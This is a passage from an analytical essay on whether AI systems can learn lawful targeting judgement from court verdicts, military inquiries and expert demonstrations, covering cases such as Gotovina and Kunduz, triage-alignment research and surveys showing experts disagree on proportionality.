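Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 900 are lawful, 80 are unlawful but not criminal, and 20 are crimes, and that courts convict someone for five of the crimes. A developer who labels the remaining 995 attacks lawful will mislabel 95. Stronger evidence in court could correct at most 15 of these errors, because the other 80 attacks are not crimes. The standard test of agreement with the labels would hide the problem, because a program that called every attack lawful would score 99.5 per cent.

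Using only attacks that went to trial, with acquittals as the lawful examples, would be worse in one respect, because the system would never see an ordinary lawful attack. Prosecutors bring cases that look criminal to them and do not indict people for careful strikes on arms depots, so the acquittals come largely from attacks that were close to the legal limit or beyond it. A system trained on them would learn to accept conduct that was nearly bad enough for a conviction.

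An unlawful attack may not lead to a conviction, in part because prosecutors must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Courts put no number on that standard, but suppose it requires judges to be 95 per cent certain. If prosecutors bring 100 cases and the evidence in each makes a crime 80 per cent likely, the judges must acquit every time. About 80 of the attacks would still have been crimes, so labelling every acquitted attack as lawful would make most of the labels wrong, even though the judges made no mistake.

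A conviction also depends on intent. A staff can breach the duty of precautions through carelessness, but carelessness is not enough to convict a commander of attacking civilians. Courts differ on what is enough. The judges in Galić accepted recklessness, which roughly means taking a known risk of hitting civilians without caring about it. Nasu notes that states deliberately left recklessness out of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The same shelling could therefore be a crime before one court and not before the other. Nasu thinks the Galić judges went too far, because they might find a commander reckless for accepting a lawful degree of risk to civilians.

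The Rome Statute also sets a higher threshold for civilian harm than Protocol I, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm would be excessive. Under the Statute, the attack is a crime only if the harm would be "clearly" excessive. The ICTY committee's report on NATO's bombing interprets the same word, in connection with environmental damage, as limiting criminal responsibility to obvious cases. Suppose that for a particular target more than 10 expected civilian deaths would be excessive, but that this becomes obvious only above 30. An attack expected to kill 20 civilians would be unlawful, but a system trained on convictions would put the limit at 30. In 2006 the ICC's prosecutor said he lacked the information to conclude that civilian deaths in Iraq had been clearly excessive, which leaves open whether any of the attacks broke Protocol I's rule.

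### The 200-metre standard in Gotovina

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region from Serb forces. Troops under Gotovina's command shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac, and at least 900 projectiles fell on Knin in a day and a half. All four towns contained military targets. The judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at those targets or at the towns as a whole.

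In 2011 the trial judges treated any shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target as aimed at that target, and every impact farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They also considered Gotovina's order to put the towns "under artillery fire", his units' reports, and testimony from witnesses who had been in Knin. They convicted him and a second general, Mladen Markač. According to the ICRC's casebook, they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years.

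Nobody had suggested 200 metres at the trial. The judges had heard three witnesses on accuracy:

- A Dutch artillery expert discussed a shell fired from 14.5 kilometres. Factors internal to the gun could shift its landing point by up to 55 metres in range, and each external factor, such as wind, by 18 to 60 metres.
- The chief of artillery in Gotovina's district gave an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance for a gun firing from 26 kilometres.
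- A United Nations officer with long experience of artillery said that landing within 400 metres was acceptable for a first shot.

In 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the 200-metre standard was an error, according to ICTY's *Judgement Summary*. The trial judges had applied it to every town and weapon, but the Croatian guns had fired on Knin from up to 27 kilometres away, much farther than in the Dutch expert's example. The guns' distance from their targets varied by as much as eight kilometres from town to town, and the army had also used rocket launchers, which were less accurate than the guns.

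The appeal judges then split three to two, according to SENSE, a news agency that followed the tribunal. The majority held that, without an established margin of error, they could not rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a legitimate target. In Knin, some of the shells might also have been meant for moving tanks and trucks. The majority acquitted both generals on all counts. They did not set another margin, and said in a footnote that they took no position on whether using weapons with a particular range of error would be lawful.

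Judge Carmel Agius, one of the two dissenters, agreed that the 200-metre margin of error was wrong but objected to discarding the evidence along with it. At least 50 projectiles had landed in parts of Knin 300 to 700 metres from any identified target. In his view, the majority had raised the margin of error "ad infinitum", which would make it practically impossible to prove an indiscriminate attack from where the shells fell. His objection is strong for the most distant impacts, since the largest margin any witness had allowed was 400 metres. But Gotovina's lawyers claimed that only 13 impacts lay beyond that distance, and the prosecution did not rebut this.

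Suppose a developer had used the impact sites as training examples, with distance to the nearest identified target as the feature. For simplicity, this example treats each impact as lawful or unlawful on its own, although the judges used the impacts as evidence about the attack as a whole.

| Impact | Distance | Label from the 2011 judgment | Label with a 400-metre margin | Label from the 2012 judgment, if "not proved" becomes "lawful" |
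|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented shell | 150 m | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Invented shell | 300 m | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Near Knin's hospital | about 450 m | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Near Knin's cemetery | about 700 m | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |

A system trained in 2011 would have learned a sharp boundary at 200 metres. It would have done very well in testing, because the trial judges had applied their standard without exception. If the developer had retrained it after the appeal, every example would have been labelled "lawful", and the system would have learned to accept any impact at any distance. The locations of the impacts and the rule on distinction had not changed, and the right label for the distant impacts after the appeal was "not proved".

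The 2011 version would also have failed with other weapons, because the judges had used the 200 metres to work out what the crews of unguided guns and rocket launchers were aiming at. If a guided bomb hit a school 150 metres from its target, the program would not flag the strike, though a reasonable investigator would want to know how such an accurate weapon had missed by so much.

The case would also have yielded fewer independent examples than it seems to contain. The trial judges had also convicted Gotovina of murder, cruel treatment and plunder, because they found that he had joined a plan to drive Serb civilians out of the region. The majority on appeal thought that the finding of a plan depended mainly on the finding of unlawful shelling, so it overturned those convictions when it rejected the shelling finding. A developer who had made dozens of examples from the judgment would have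 had to change all of them at once. It would still have been absurd to relabel the murders as lawful, because the acquittal concerned the generals' responsibility for the murders and not whether soldiers may murder civilians.

### A decision not to investigate

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 9 June 1999. A committee reviewed the campaign to advise the ICTY's prosecutor whether to open an investigation. It did not consider whether NATO was entitled to go to war, because the tribunal had no power over that question. The incidents on its list included attacks on a refugee convoy near Djakovica, which killed 70 to 75 civilians, and on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three. The committee relied entirely on documents and did not travel to Yugoslavia. It sent NATO a list of questions in February 2000 and received a general reply three months later.

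The committee recommended against any investigation. Amnesty International (2000) reports that Del Ponte told the United Nations Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted the recommendation. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, quotes the committee as reasoning that in all cases "either the law is not sufficiently clear or investigations are unlikely" to produce enough evidence for charges.

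Neither unclear law nor missing evidence amounts to a finding that the attacks were lawful. More facts about the convoy would help if evidence is missing, but if the law is unclear, lawyers have to settle what the rule means. The committee discussed five incidents separately, but in its general statement it didn't specify which ground applied to which incident. Until someone can establish which ground applied to an incident, the developer should leave its legal label blank.

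Nasu quotes the committee as finding it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the attack on the embassy, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. That finding does not settle whether the person who identified the wrong building took feasible precautions.

The committee also looked mainly at incidents that killed civilians. It asked NATO about every incident that appeared to have killed three or more, but it found very little usable information on attacks that hurt nobody. It would probably not have commented on a reckless attack that happened to cause no casualties, like strike B in the earlier example.

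### Kunduz and Kabul

Armed forces also investigate themselves. Their investigators can read classified files, watch aircraft recordings and question crews, usually without waiting for another government's permission. They don't have to prove a crime to find that someone broke the law.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held compound. The coordinates they received led them to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted the description. Nasu summarises US Central Command's finding as human errors and equipment failures "short of a war crime".

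In its published summary of April 2016, Central Command went further than that phrase suggests. It found that some of those involved had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and their own rules of engagement. It did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen service members faced administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. The case therefore belongs to the middle band and would be missing from a dataset of convictions.

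On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military believed a man in a white car was about to carry out a bombing for Islamic State, but he worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He also said that video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, but that a viewer could easily have missed the child.

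Both strikes began with a mistaken identification, yet a developer who copied the official findings would label Kunduz unlawful and Kabul lawful. The difference may be justified, because the charity had given the American military its hospital's coordinates, while nobody had warned the military about the aid worker's car. But the public conclusions on Kabul contain too little legal reasoning for an outsider to judge. The investigators also belonged to the armed forces they were investigating, and both cases are unusual because they drew the attention of the world's press.

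The factual findings in these inquiries are more useful than their verdicts. "The coordinates did not match the building" and "a child was visible before launch" can each be a label. So can "the analysts discounted evidence against their first impression", though applying it takes somewhat more judgement. A system trained to detect such facts could warn a crew before they fired, whether or not Said was right about the law.

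### Why doubt works in opposite directions

Nasu explains many of these gaps by distinguishing the operational application of the law from its adjudicative application. In operations, the law guides people before they act, through training, instructions and supervision by commanders. In adjudication, outsiders apply it afterwards to punish someone, compensate victims or establish a state's responsibility. He argues that the two differ even where everyone agrees on what the rule means, because outsiders rarely see what the commander saw and need proof before they can find a violation.

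The difference matters most when someone's status is in doubt. Under Article 50, doubt protects the person who might be attacked, whereas in a criminal court it helps the accused. Nasu cites the *Strugar* appeal, in which the ICTY's judges held that they could not convict anyone of killing civilians while a reasonable doubt remained about whether the victims were taking part in hostilities.

Suppose the information available before an attack indicates a 40 per cent chance that a man is a fighter. An officer who follows Article 50 should not fire. If the officer fires anyway and prosecutors can show nothing more, the judges must acquit, because a 40 per cent chance that the victim was a fighter is far more than a reasonable doubt. If reasonable doubt means any chance above 5 per cent, a system trained on verdicts would learn that it may recommend attacking someone who is 94 per cent likely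 to be a civilian. The example is simplified, since judges also consider what the attacker could reasonably have believed, but it shows how using verdicts as labels can turn a protection for defendants into a permission to attack.

Other bodies require less proof than criminal courts, and Nasu thinks several have found violations too readily. He criticises United Nations inquiries on Gaza and Lebanon for inferring violations from the damage and the number of dead, without knowing what the attackers were aiming at. If he is right, a system trained on their findings would learn to treat casualties as proof of illegality. He wants outside reviewers to defer to commanders where they lack military expertise or information, and to concentrate on conduct that could not have been justified.

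That is reasonable advice for a criminal court, but using it to label training data would let an army obtain favourable labels by keeping its files secret. Nasu himself says that the gap between the two applications does not justify reducing the law to what outsiders can verify, and that states remain bound by all of it.

The same attack can receive opposite findings. During the battle of Chora, in Afghanistan in June 2007, aircraft bombed a walled residential complex. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Afghan human rights commission found no violation, and said one could conclude that the force was not disproportionate to the military advantage. In 2022 a civil court in The Hague held that the bombing had been indiscriminate, because a reasonable commander would not have had enough information to treat the complex as a military objective. The investigators' conclusion was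 about proportionality and the court's was about distinction, so the developer could record both under separate rules, but would have to discard one if the data had only a single column marked "lawful".

Some findings depend on conduct across several attacks. In the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, two of four Eritrean sorties against the airfield at Mekele dropped cluster munitions on a civilian neighbourhood instead. The commission that later decided the two countries' claims did not conclude that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, and it could not determine what had gone wrong. It still found "a lack of essential care", partly because the failure had happened more than once and Eritrea had not acted to prevent another. Nasu approves of this attention to patterns. A training set with one row per strike would omit the pattern, because no row would show that the same mistake had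 happened before or what the air force did afterwards.

### What the records are good for

A conviction that has survived appeal is a reliable example of unlawful conduct because the standard of proof is so high. Developers can use it to mark clear violations, such as shooting prisoners or deliberately sniping at civilians. Findings like those on Kunduz and Mekele can supply a few examples for the middle band. Examples of lawful conduct have to come from other sources, and developers should not take them from acquittals, closed inquiries or decisions not to investigate.

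Each entry should also record who made the finding, what rule and standard of proof they applied, and whether the result was "breach", "no breach", "not proved" or "not examined". A reversal like the one in Gotovina would then change an entry from "breach" to "not proved", without turning a shell near a hospital into an example of good practice.

There are too few judgments on air strikes and artillery to train a system, and many of the clear violations can easily be written as rules instead. The records are better suited to testing, which needs dozens of well-documented cases rather than thousands. A tester could give a system the information that the Kunduz crew had and see whether it reports the mismatch between the coordinates and the building. Failing would be a good reason to reject the system, but passing would reveal little about how the system would handle the doubtful attacks that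 courts never judge.

Testing large language models requires extra care because their training data probably includes the famous judgments. A tester could present the evidence of the three artillery witnesses from Gotovina and ask what margin of error it establishes. A good system should answer that the evidence does not establish one. If the system answers "200 metres", it may be repeating the trial judgment, and the tester should try again with different names, guns and distances.

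## Can a system learn lawful judgement from expert demonstrations?

Courts and investigators have examined too few attacks to train a system, and most of those attacks were unusual. An army could instead show ordinary cases to qualified officers and military lawyers, record what each of them decides, and train a model to decide as they did. These recorded decisions are called expert demonstrations. Because the army picks the cases, it can include the rejected targets that its archives lack. It can also ask the experts whether an attack would be lawful on the information in the file, a label it can't get from existing databases.

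Training a system on expert demonstrations assumes that qualified people who see the same file will mostly agree. Researchers have tested this assumption for proportionality judgements, and it looks false except perhaps in extreme cases.

### Copying what experts do

An expert might receive a file that shows what the staff knew before the attack. She chooses among options such as approving the strike, rejecting it or ordering more surveillance, and writes down her reasons. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. Training maximises the sum

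log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) + log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) + … + log π(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

Here *s* is a situation, *a* is what the expert did in it, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model assigns to that action. The logarithm is close to zero when this probability is near 1 and becomes a large negative number as it approaches zero, so the sum falls most when the model assigns almost no probability to something an expert did.

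The calculation does not include the law, so the model's score shows only how the experts split, as with the review boards' labels on detainees. If seven out of ten experts approve a strike, the score will be 0.7, even if the three who refused were the only ones who had read the whole file.

The written reasons help with this. If one of the three noted that the photograph of the building was four years old, the developer can ask the other nine to look again. A language model can also learn to write reasons before it gives a decision, so that a lawyer can see when it has applied the wrong rule. But experts do not always know what influenced them, and a model that has learned their style can write plausible reasons for a bad decision.

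### Why small errors accumulate

An operation is usually a series of decisions. The staff decide where to send the drone, how long to watch, which weapon to use and whether to call the attack off, and each decision affects what they know when they make the next. Suppose the experts would keep a drone over a house for six hours, but the model moves it after two. The model must then judge the strike without knowing who came home in the evening. The demonstrations don't cover this situation because no expert was ever in it. Distribution shift is the engineering term for such a difference between the training cases and the cases met in use, and here the model's own mistake caused it.

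Let *ε* be the chance that the model departs from the experts at any one decision, as long as it has made no mistake so far, and let *T* be the number of decisions. If every mistake stood alone, one would expect *εT* of them. In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake and gets everything afterwards wrong. The chance that it has gone wrong by decision *t* is 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵗ. Adding this up over all *T* decisions gives roughly *εT*²/2 wrong decisions when *εT* is small. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the totals are:

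| Decisions in the operation | Expected errors if each stands alone | Expected errors if the model never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | about 2 |
| 40 | 0.4 | about 7 |

Real systems will mostly fall between the two columns, since some mistakes do no harm and the staff will notice others. The usual remedy is to run the model in a simulator, let it make mistakes, ask experts what they would do from there, and add their answers to the training data. This takes a lot of the experts' time. The problem doesn't arise in this form for a system that gives a single recommendation on a finished file, but testing a system on finished files reveals little about how it would run a whole operation.

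### Learning from rankings or from goals

Experts who can't name an acceptable number of deaths may still find it easy to compare two plans. To learn from ranked pairs, a developer shows them plans A and B, asks which is better, and fits a score *r* to each plan so that

probability that an expert prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Developers can have experts rank plans and use a formula to turn the rankings into scores, a method AI companies use to make chatbots more helpful. If plan A scores one point more than plan B, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of experts will prefer A. Only the difference counts, so a developer could add 100 to every score without changing any prediction. The scores therefore don't show which plans are lawful. Suppose experts rank three ways of attacking a radar, with 5, 20 and 100 expected civilian deaths. They will probably agree on the order, but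 some may think that even the first plan is unlawful. The developer can provide a reference point by including "do not attack" among the options, provided that the experts rank it on legal grounds and not because ammunition is short.

It's also possible to infer the experts' goals. The developer assumes that they act as though they were maximising some quantity, such as

value = military advantage − *λ* × expected civilian deaths

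and looks for the *λ* that makes their recorded choices most probable. If an officer accepts four expected deaths for an advantage of 10 but refuses six, *λ* lies between about 1.7 and 2.5. A correctly inferred goal would be very useful, because it would still apply after the drone has left, where there is no expert decision to copy.

But military advantage has no unit, so someone has to invent the figure of 10. The officer's choices also fit many goals, since he may have refused because of the law, his career or an order that capped deaths at five. And because the formula weighs every harm against military advantage, it would permit a deliberate attack on civilians if the advantage were large enough. The rule of distinction forbids such attacks whatever the advantage, so developers would have to impose that rule separately.

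### In the Moment

The closest public attempt to match software to expert decision-makers is in battlefield medicine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds In the Moment, a programme on decisions where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Its main test case is triage, in which a medic with too little time or equipment decides whom to treat first. The programme has also funded civilian research, such as *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

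Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published a set of 62 triage scenarios. Each one describes a situation and offers several choices, which differ in how strongly they express some attribute of the person deciding. The researchers chose six attributes from earlier literature and from interviews with triage experts:

| Attribute | What someone high in it tends to do | Scenarios |
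|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when this seems to waste time or effort | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat patients alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer a predictable result, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries | 12 |
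| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people, even if some patients get no care | 21 |

In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief is more badly injured. A medic who gives little weight to what each patient morally deserves treats the thief first, while a medic who gives it a lot of weight treats the other patient first.

To steer a language model toward a chosen kind of medic, the team described the attribute in the model's system prompt and combined repeated answers by voting. To target high fairness, for example, they asked the model five times with the high-fairness description and five times with the low-fairness one. They counted the first five answers as votes for the options named and the other five as votes against. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 matched the high targets in 49 per cent of cases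 and the low targets in 51 per cent. With the descriptions and voting, it matched them in 83 and 86 per cent. Falcon 7B, a smaller model, stayed below 50 per cent on both.

Hu and colleagues gave the models instructions instead of training them on anyone's decisions, so none of this is imitation learning. They did this because there was so little data on how medics with different values decide. The researchers who wrote the scenarios also wrote the labels, which they designed to be obvious to a human reader, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. A score of 86 per cent therefore means that the model usually recognised which option fitted a description. It does not show that a real medic with that attribute would have chosen the same option.

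Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), from the same company, gave the scenarios to four newer models in *ALIGN* and steered them with descriptions alone. The models averaged between 66 and 75 per cent, against about 50 without steering. A score near 50 is expected without steering because a model that ignores its target gives the same answer for both targets and is usually right for one. A model with 70 billion weights did no better than one with 7 billion. The best result, 83 per cent, came from Kaleido, a separate model that rates how relevant a value is to a choice and whether the choice supports it. Kaleido answered every protocol-focus question correctly, but there were only six (three scenarios with two targets each), and it scored 50 per cent on fairness.

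Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois reported in *DecisionFlow* that the original dataset was small and contained "frequent alignment errors". They revised the scenarios and expanded their number to 200. Their method has the model list the options and their features in a table, weight the features and choose the option with the highest total. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it reached 90.5 per cent on high targets but only 68 per cent on low ones. The model was evidently worse at acting like someone who cares little for an attribute. That may be welcome when the attribute is fairness, but it means some decision-makers are harder to represent than others. If the original labels contained as many errors as Chen's team suggests, the earlier scores are also less exact than they look.

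### From triage to targeting

Medics choose among patients they want to save, and several orders of treatment may be defensible, so it can make sense to match triage software to the medic's own values. In targeting, a commander is held to the reasonable commander standard whatever his own values. A system matched to a commander with little regard for civilians would give him recommendations he agreed with, and he might then approve unlawful attacks more readily.

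This can go wrong even in triage. Article 10 of Protocol I forbids any distinction among the wounded on grounds other than medical ones. If the thief and the other patient had been wounded in a war, a system set to high moral desert would recommend a breach of the law. No label in the dataset flags the breach, because high and low moral desert are equally valid targets there.

The attributes would also need replacing. A utilitarian medic compares lives with other lives, but proportionality requires comparing lives with military advantage, which none of the six attributes covers. A medic can usually examine the patient, but a targeting staff may have only a phone signal and an old photograph, and the enemy may be trying to mislead them. The triage scenarios also supply a fixed list of choices, whereas much of the skill in targeting is thinking of another option, such as waiting until the workers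 have left the building.

### Asking 1,483 people for a number

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a philosopher and a political scientist in Israel, led the fullest test of whether experts agree on proportionality. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, published it in a law journal, and a Hebrew report, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), gives detailed figures. They questioned three groups:

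- 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war. About 70 per cent considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation.
- 234 military officers, roughly half American and half Israeli. More than 60 per cent had combat experience, and they had served for 17 years on average.
- 960 American civilians who were neither academics nor officers.

Every participant read two scenarios from the same war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks of fighting A has a chance to strike. In one scenario the target is B's general headquarters, which has considerable strategic value. In the other it is a fairly small air base, one of three, whose loss would reduce B's ability to launch air strikes in the area. Both targets are next to a densely populated district, and the chance will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers stipulated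 that A could not gain the advantage in a less harmful way.

Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. More than 89 per cent of the academics and 94 per cent of the officers accepted each target, compared with 70 to 74 per cent of the civilians. Those who accepted it could then say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, that it was permissible even if it killed almost any number of them, or that it was permissible up to a number of deaths they named. They could also decline to answer. Academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the civilians did, which suggests that they understood the principle of proportionality better.

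The table shows the numbers people gave. The "middle half" is the range containing half of the answers, with a quarter below it and a quarter above.

| Acceptable civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | American civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

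Some answers were enormous. The officers' mean for the headquarters was 11,448, and a single answer of one million would account for most of that. Respondents disagreed even without such answers. In the middle half of the academics' answers, the highest figure was ten times the lowest.

The researchers set a modest test for reasonable agreement: the middle half of a group's answers should span a range no wider than the group's median. They divided the academics and the officers by nationality, and none of the four groups met the test for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters. American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43 times. Their range was 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers, who also accepted fewer deaths. Answers differed little between academic disciplines, or between officers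 with and without combat experience.

These figures come from a minority of the academics. For the headquarters, the table includes answers from 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers. It leaves out anyone who rejected the target, chose an extreme answer or declined to answer. A developer who paid similar experts for numerical labels might get them from fewer than a quarter of the academics, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

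The academics and officers did respond to military advantage, on average accepting more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the civilians showed no significant difference. This suggests that experts would agree much more on ranked pairs than on numbers, because they share a sense of which target is worth more. But rankings would leave out how many deaths a target justifies, which is where the experts disagree. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing figure as a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of casualties, much like *λ* in the formula above. He said the team had hoped the experts would supply it, "but they couldn't".

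The researchers also varied three details that should not matter. Some participants read that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths, some read about the attack as a past event, and the order of the scenarios changed. Statman and colleagues conclude that such details biased the academics and the civilians but not the officers. The evidence for this is weak. The clearest effect among the academics, who tended to accept more deaths if they saw the headquarters scenario first, is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. Too few officers gave numbers for the study to rule out effects of the same size among them.

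### Politics, hindsight and wording

An earlier experiment shows where some of the disagreement may come from. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, gave 331 Israeli legal experts a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. "Experts" is a loose term here, since half of them were studying for a master's degree in law. Each person read one of 16 versions, which combined four purposes for the attack with four levels of risk to other people, and judged whether the plan was proportionate.

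Some facts changed participants' answers in the way the law would suggest. Moving the attack out of the city raised the probability of approval by 24 percentage points, and a plan meant to prevent an attack was 20 points more likely to be approved than one meant as punishment. Other facts that should matter made little difference. For example, participants were no more likely to approve when the attack the plan was meant to prevent was more severe.

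Approval varied more with politics than with any of these facts. The probability of approval was 91 per cent for people who placed themselves on the right (the hawks in Israeli politics), 78 per cent for the centre and 52 per cent for the left (the doves). The researchers assigned the facts at random but could not assign political views, so the link with politics is only a correlation, though a strong one. Hawks and doves responded similarly to the facts and differed mainly in how willing they were to approve a plan to begin with.

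An army that collects demonstrations would therefore influence the labels when it chooses its panel. On these figures, a panel of eight hawks and two doves would approve about 83 per cent of such plans, and a panel of two hawks and eight doves about 60 per cent. A model trained on the first panel's decisions would learn a higher rate of approval from the same files. Recording the reasoning step by step might not reduce this difference much. The participants also answered separate questions on the plan's goal, its effectiveness, the alternatives and the final balance. Fewer plans passed when they had to pass on all four questions, but the political gap did not shrink.

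Hindsight may also cause errors, because annotators may know how a strike turned out, particularly if the files come from a famous war. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested for this effect in laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. A developer could run a similar check on its own annotators by giving two groups the same file with different endings. If 40 per cent of annotators call the strike unlawful when they read that nobody died, and 70 per cent when they read that nine people died, the ending has changed the label for nearly a third of them. In Statman's experiment, academics and civilians tended to accept more deaths when the attack had already happened, which may point to the opposite effect, but this is weak evidence too.

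In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (2022, revised 2025), van Aaken and Sarel compared administrative judges with law students and other students, and found that the wording of a case barely affected the judges' views on proportionality. Their experiment concerned constitutional law, where judges ask whether the state has restricted a right too much, so the finding may not apply to the law of armed conflict. The experiment also measured consistency across wordings, which does not guarantee that judges agree with each other. If two judges consistently disagree, a model trained on both would learn from incompatible labels.

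### What experts may still agree on

One reply is that people who disagree over an exact number can still agree on clear cases. In 2000, the ICTY committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia expected commanders with different doctrines and combat experience to disagree in close cases, but thought that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate. Responding to their own findings, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan likewise argue that experts can reliably recognise blatantly excessive harm, and suggest that the drafters of the rule may have had only such cases in mind.

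The published figures allow a rough check. Someone who accepts up to 125 deaths would approve a strike expected to kill 100 and reject one expected to kill 200, so the quartiles show how an expert panel would have voted on the headquarters:

| Expected civilian deaths | Academics who would approve | Officers who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 75% | More than 75% |
| 50 | About 75% | About 50% |
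| 125 | About 50% | 25% to 50% |
| 500 | About 25% | Less than 25% |
| 1,000 | Less than 25% | Less than 25% |

Agreement seems to grow toward both ends, but the quartiles don't show whether "more than 75%" means 76% or 99%. They also exclude people who would accept no civilian deaths and would therefore vote against the strike in the first row. Nearly all experts would very plausibly reject a strike expected to kill 300 civilians to destroy one truck, but the experiment didn't include a case that lopsided.

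If the reply is right, demonstrations could train a system to warn of blatantly excessive attacks, which might help a tired staff working through a long list. But Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan believe that most attacks fall between the extremes. For those attacks, a model can report only how its experts split. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by three members of the team, doubts that experts can give practical guidance on such dilemmas. It proposes viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. A developer could choose people of good character and train a model to imitate them, but the model would copy only their choices, and the choices of two equally conscientious officers may differ by hundreds of deaths.

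Amichai Cohen, a professor of international law who commented on the Hebrew report, thinks the researchers asked for the wrong thing. He says the treaty's wording is deliberately vague, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care, from precautions before the attack to an investigation afterwards. He notes that international courts have never convicted anyone merely because too many civilians died, and that in the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also neglected precautions.

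On Cohen's view, the experts would demonstrate which checks they would make before this attack and what would lead them to postpone it, instead of naming a number. They would probably agree more about these questions, because the answers depend more on professional practice and less on the value of a life, though Statman's experiment did not test this. Cohen's approach does not remove the problem entirely, because a commander who has taken every feasible precaution may still expect 60 deaths and have to decide whether to attack.

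Mordechai Kremnitzer, a criminal lawyer who co-wrote the 2016 study, wants to make the rule less vague. He suggests that planners ask what loss among their own civilians they would consider acceptable if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. He also wants them to express military advantage in lives saved wherever they can, so that it is measured in the same unit as civilian loss. Since courts have decided so few cases, he suggests mock trials on varied situations. The record of a mock trial would be an unusually good demonstration for a developer to use, because it would contain the arguments the judges rejected as well as their decision.

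### The questionnaire and the command post

In all the proportionality experiments described here, people judged written cases, and no lives depended on their answers. Statman's participants knew from the scenario that the target was a headquarters. A real military staff would have to establish that, perhaps in ten minutes, while their own soldiers were under fire.

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan write that officers and soldiers tend to use force more freely when it seems necessary to protect soldiers or civilian sites than under less threatening conditions. The Israeli officers in their experiment were the more restrained group. Yet if Yuval Abraham's sources are right, which the IDF denies, a few years later the Israeli army was willing to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. A headquarters and a junior fighter are too different as targets to compare directly, but nobody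 could have predicted that policy from the questionnaire.

The 2016 study suggests a difference in the other direction, with the facts probably mattering more in real decisions than they did in the survey, and political views less. Neither guess has much evidence behind it. States classify their proportionality assessments, partly to keep the enemy from predicting their operations, so outsiders can't compare officers' survey answers with the same officers' decisions in war.

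A developer who wants lawful decisions rather than typical ones may prefer answers given in calm conditions. The reasonable commander standard describes how people should decide, and fear and anger are poor reasons for accepting more civilian deaths. But the standard also allows for the attacker's actual circumstances. A lawyer who is not under time pressure may forget this and demand another day of drone footage that the staff had no time to collect.

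An army could run an exercise to measure how time pressure changes officers' judgements. Officers would first work against the clock on files that arrive piece by piece, with some items missing and others wrong. Some weeks later they would judge the same files without a time limit, mixed with new ones to make them harder to recognise. Suppose an officer approved a strike under pressure but rejects it on the second reading. If she now gives more weight to the families in the building, on the same facts, the later answer is probably the better label. If she rejects it because of a detail on page 40 that no staff could have reached in ten minutes, the earlier answer may be fairer to the commander.

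## Whose judgement should count when experts and states disagree?

Qualified people who read the same file in calm conditions may still give different answers, as the experiments on proportionality found. An army that trains a system on their answers has to decide deliberately whose to use, because otherwise the contractor who recruits the annotators will decide.

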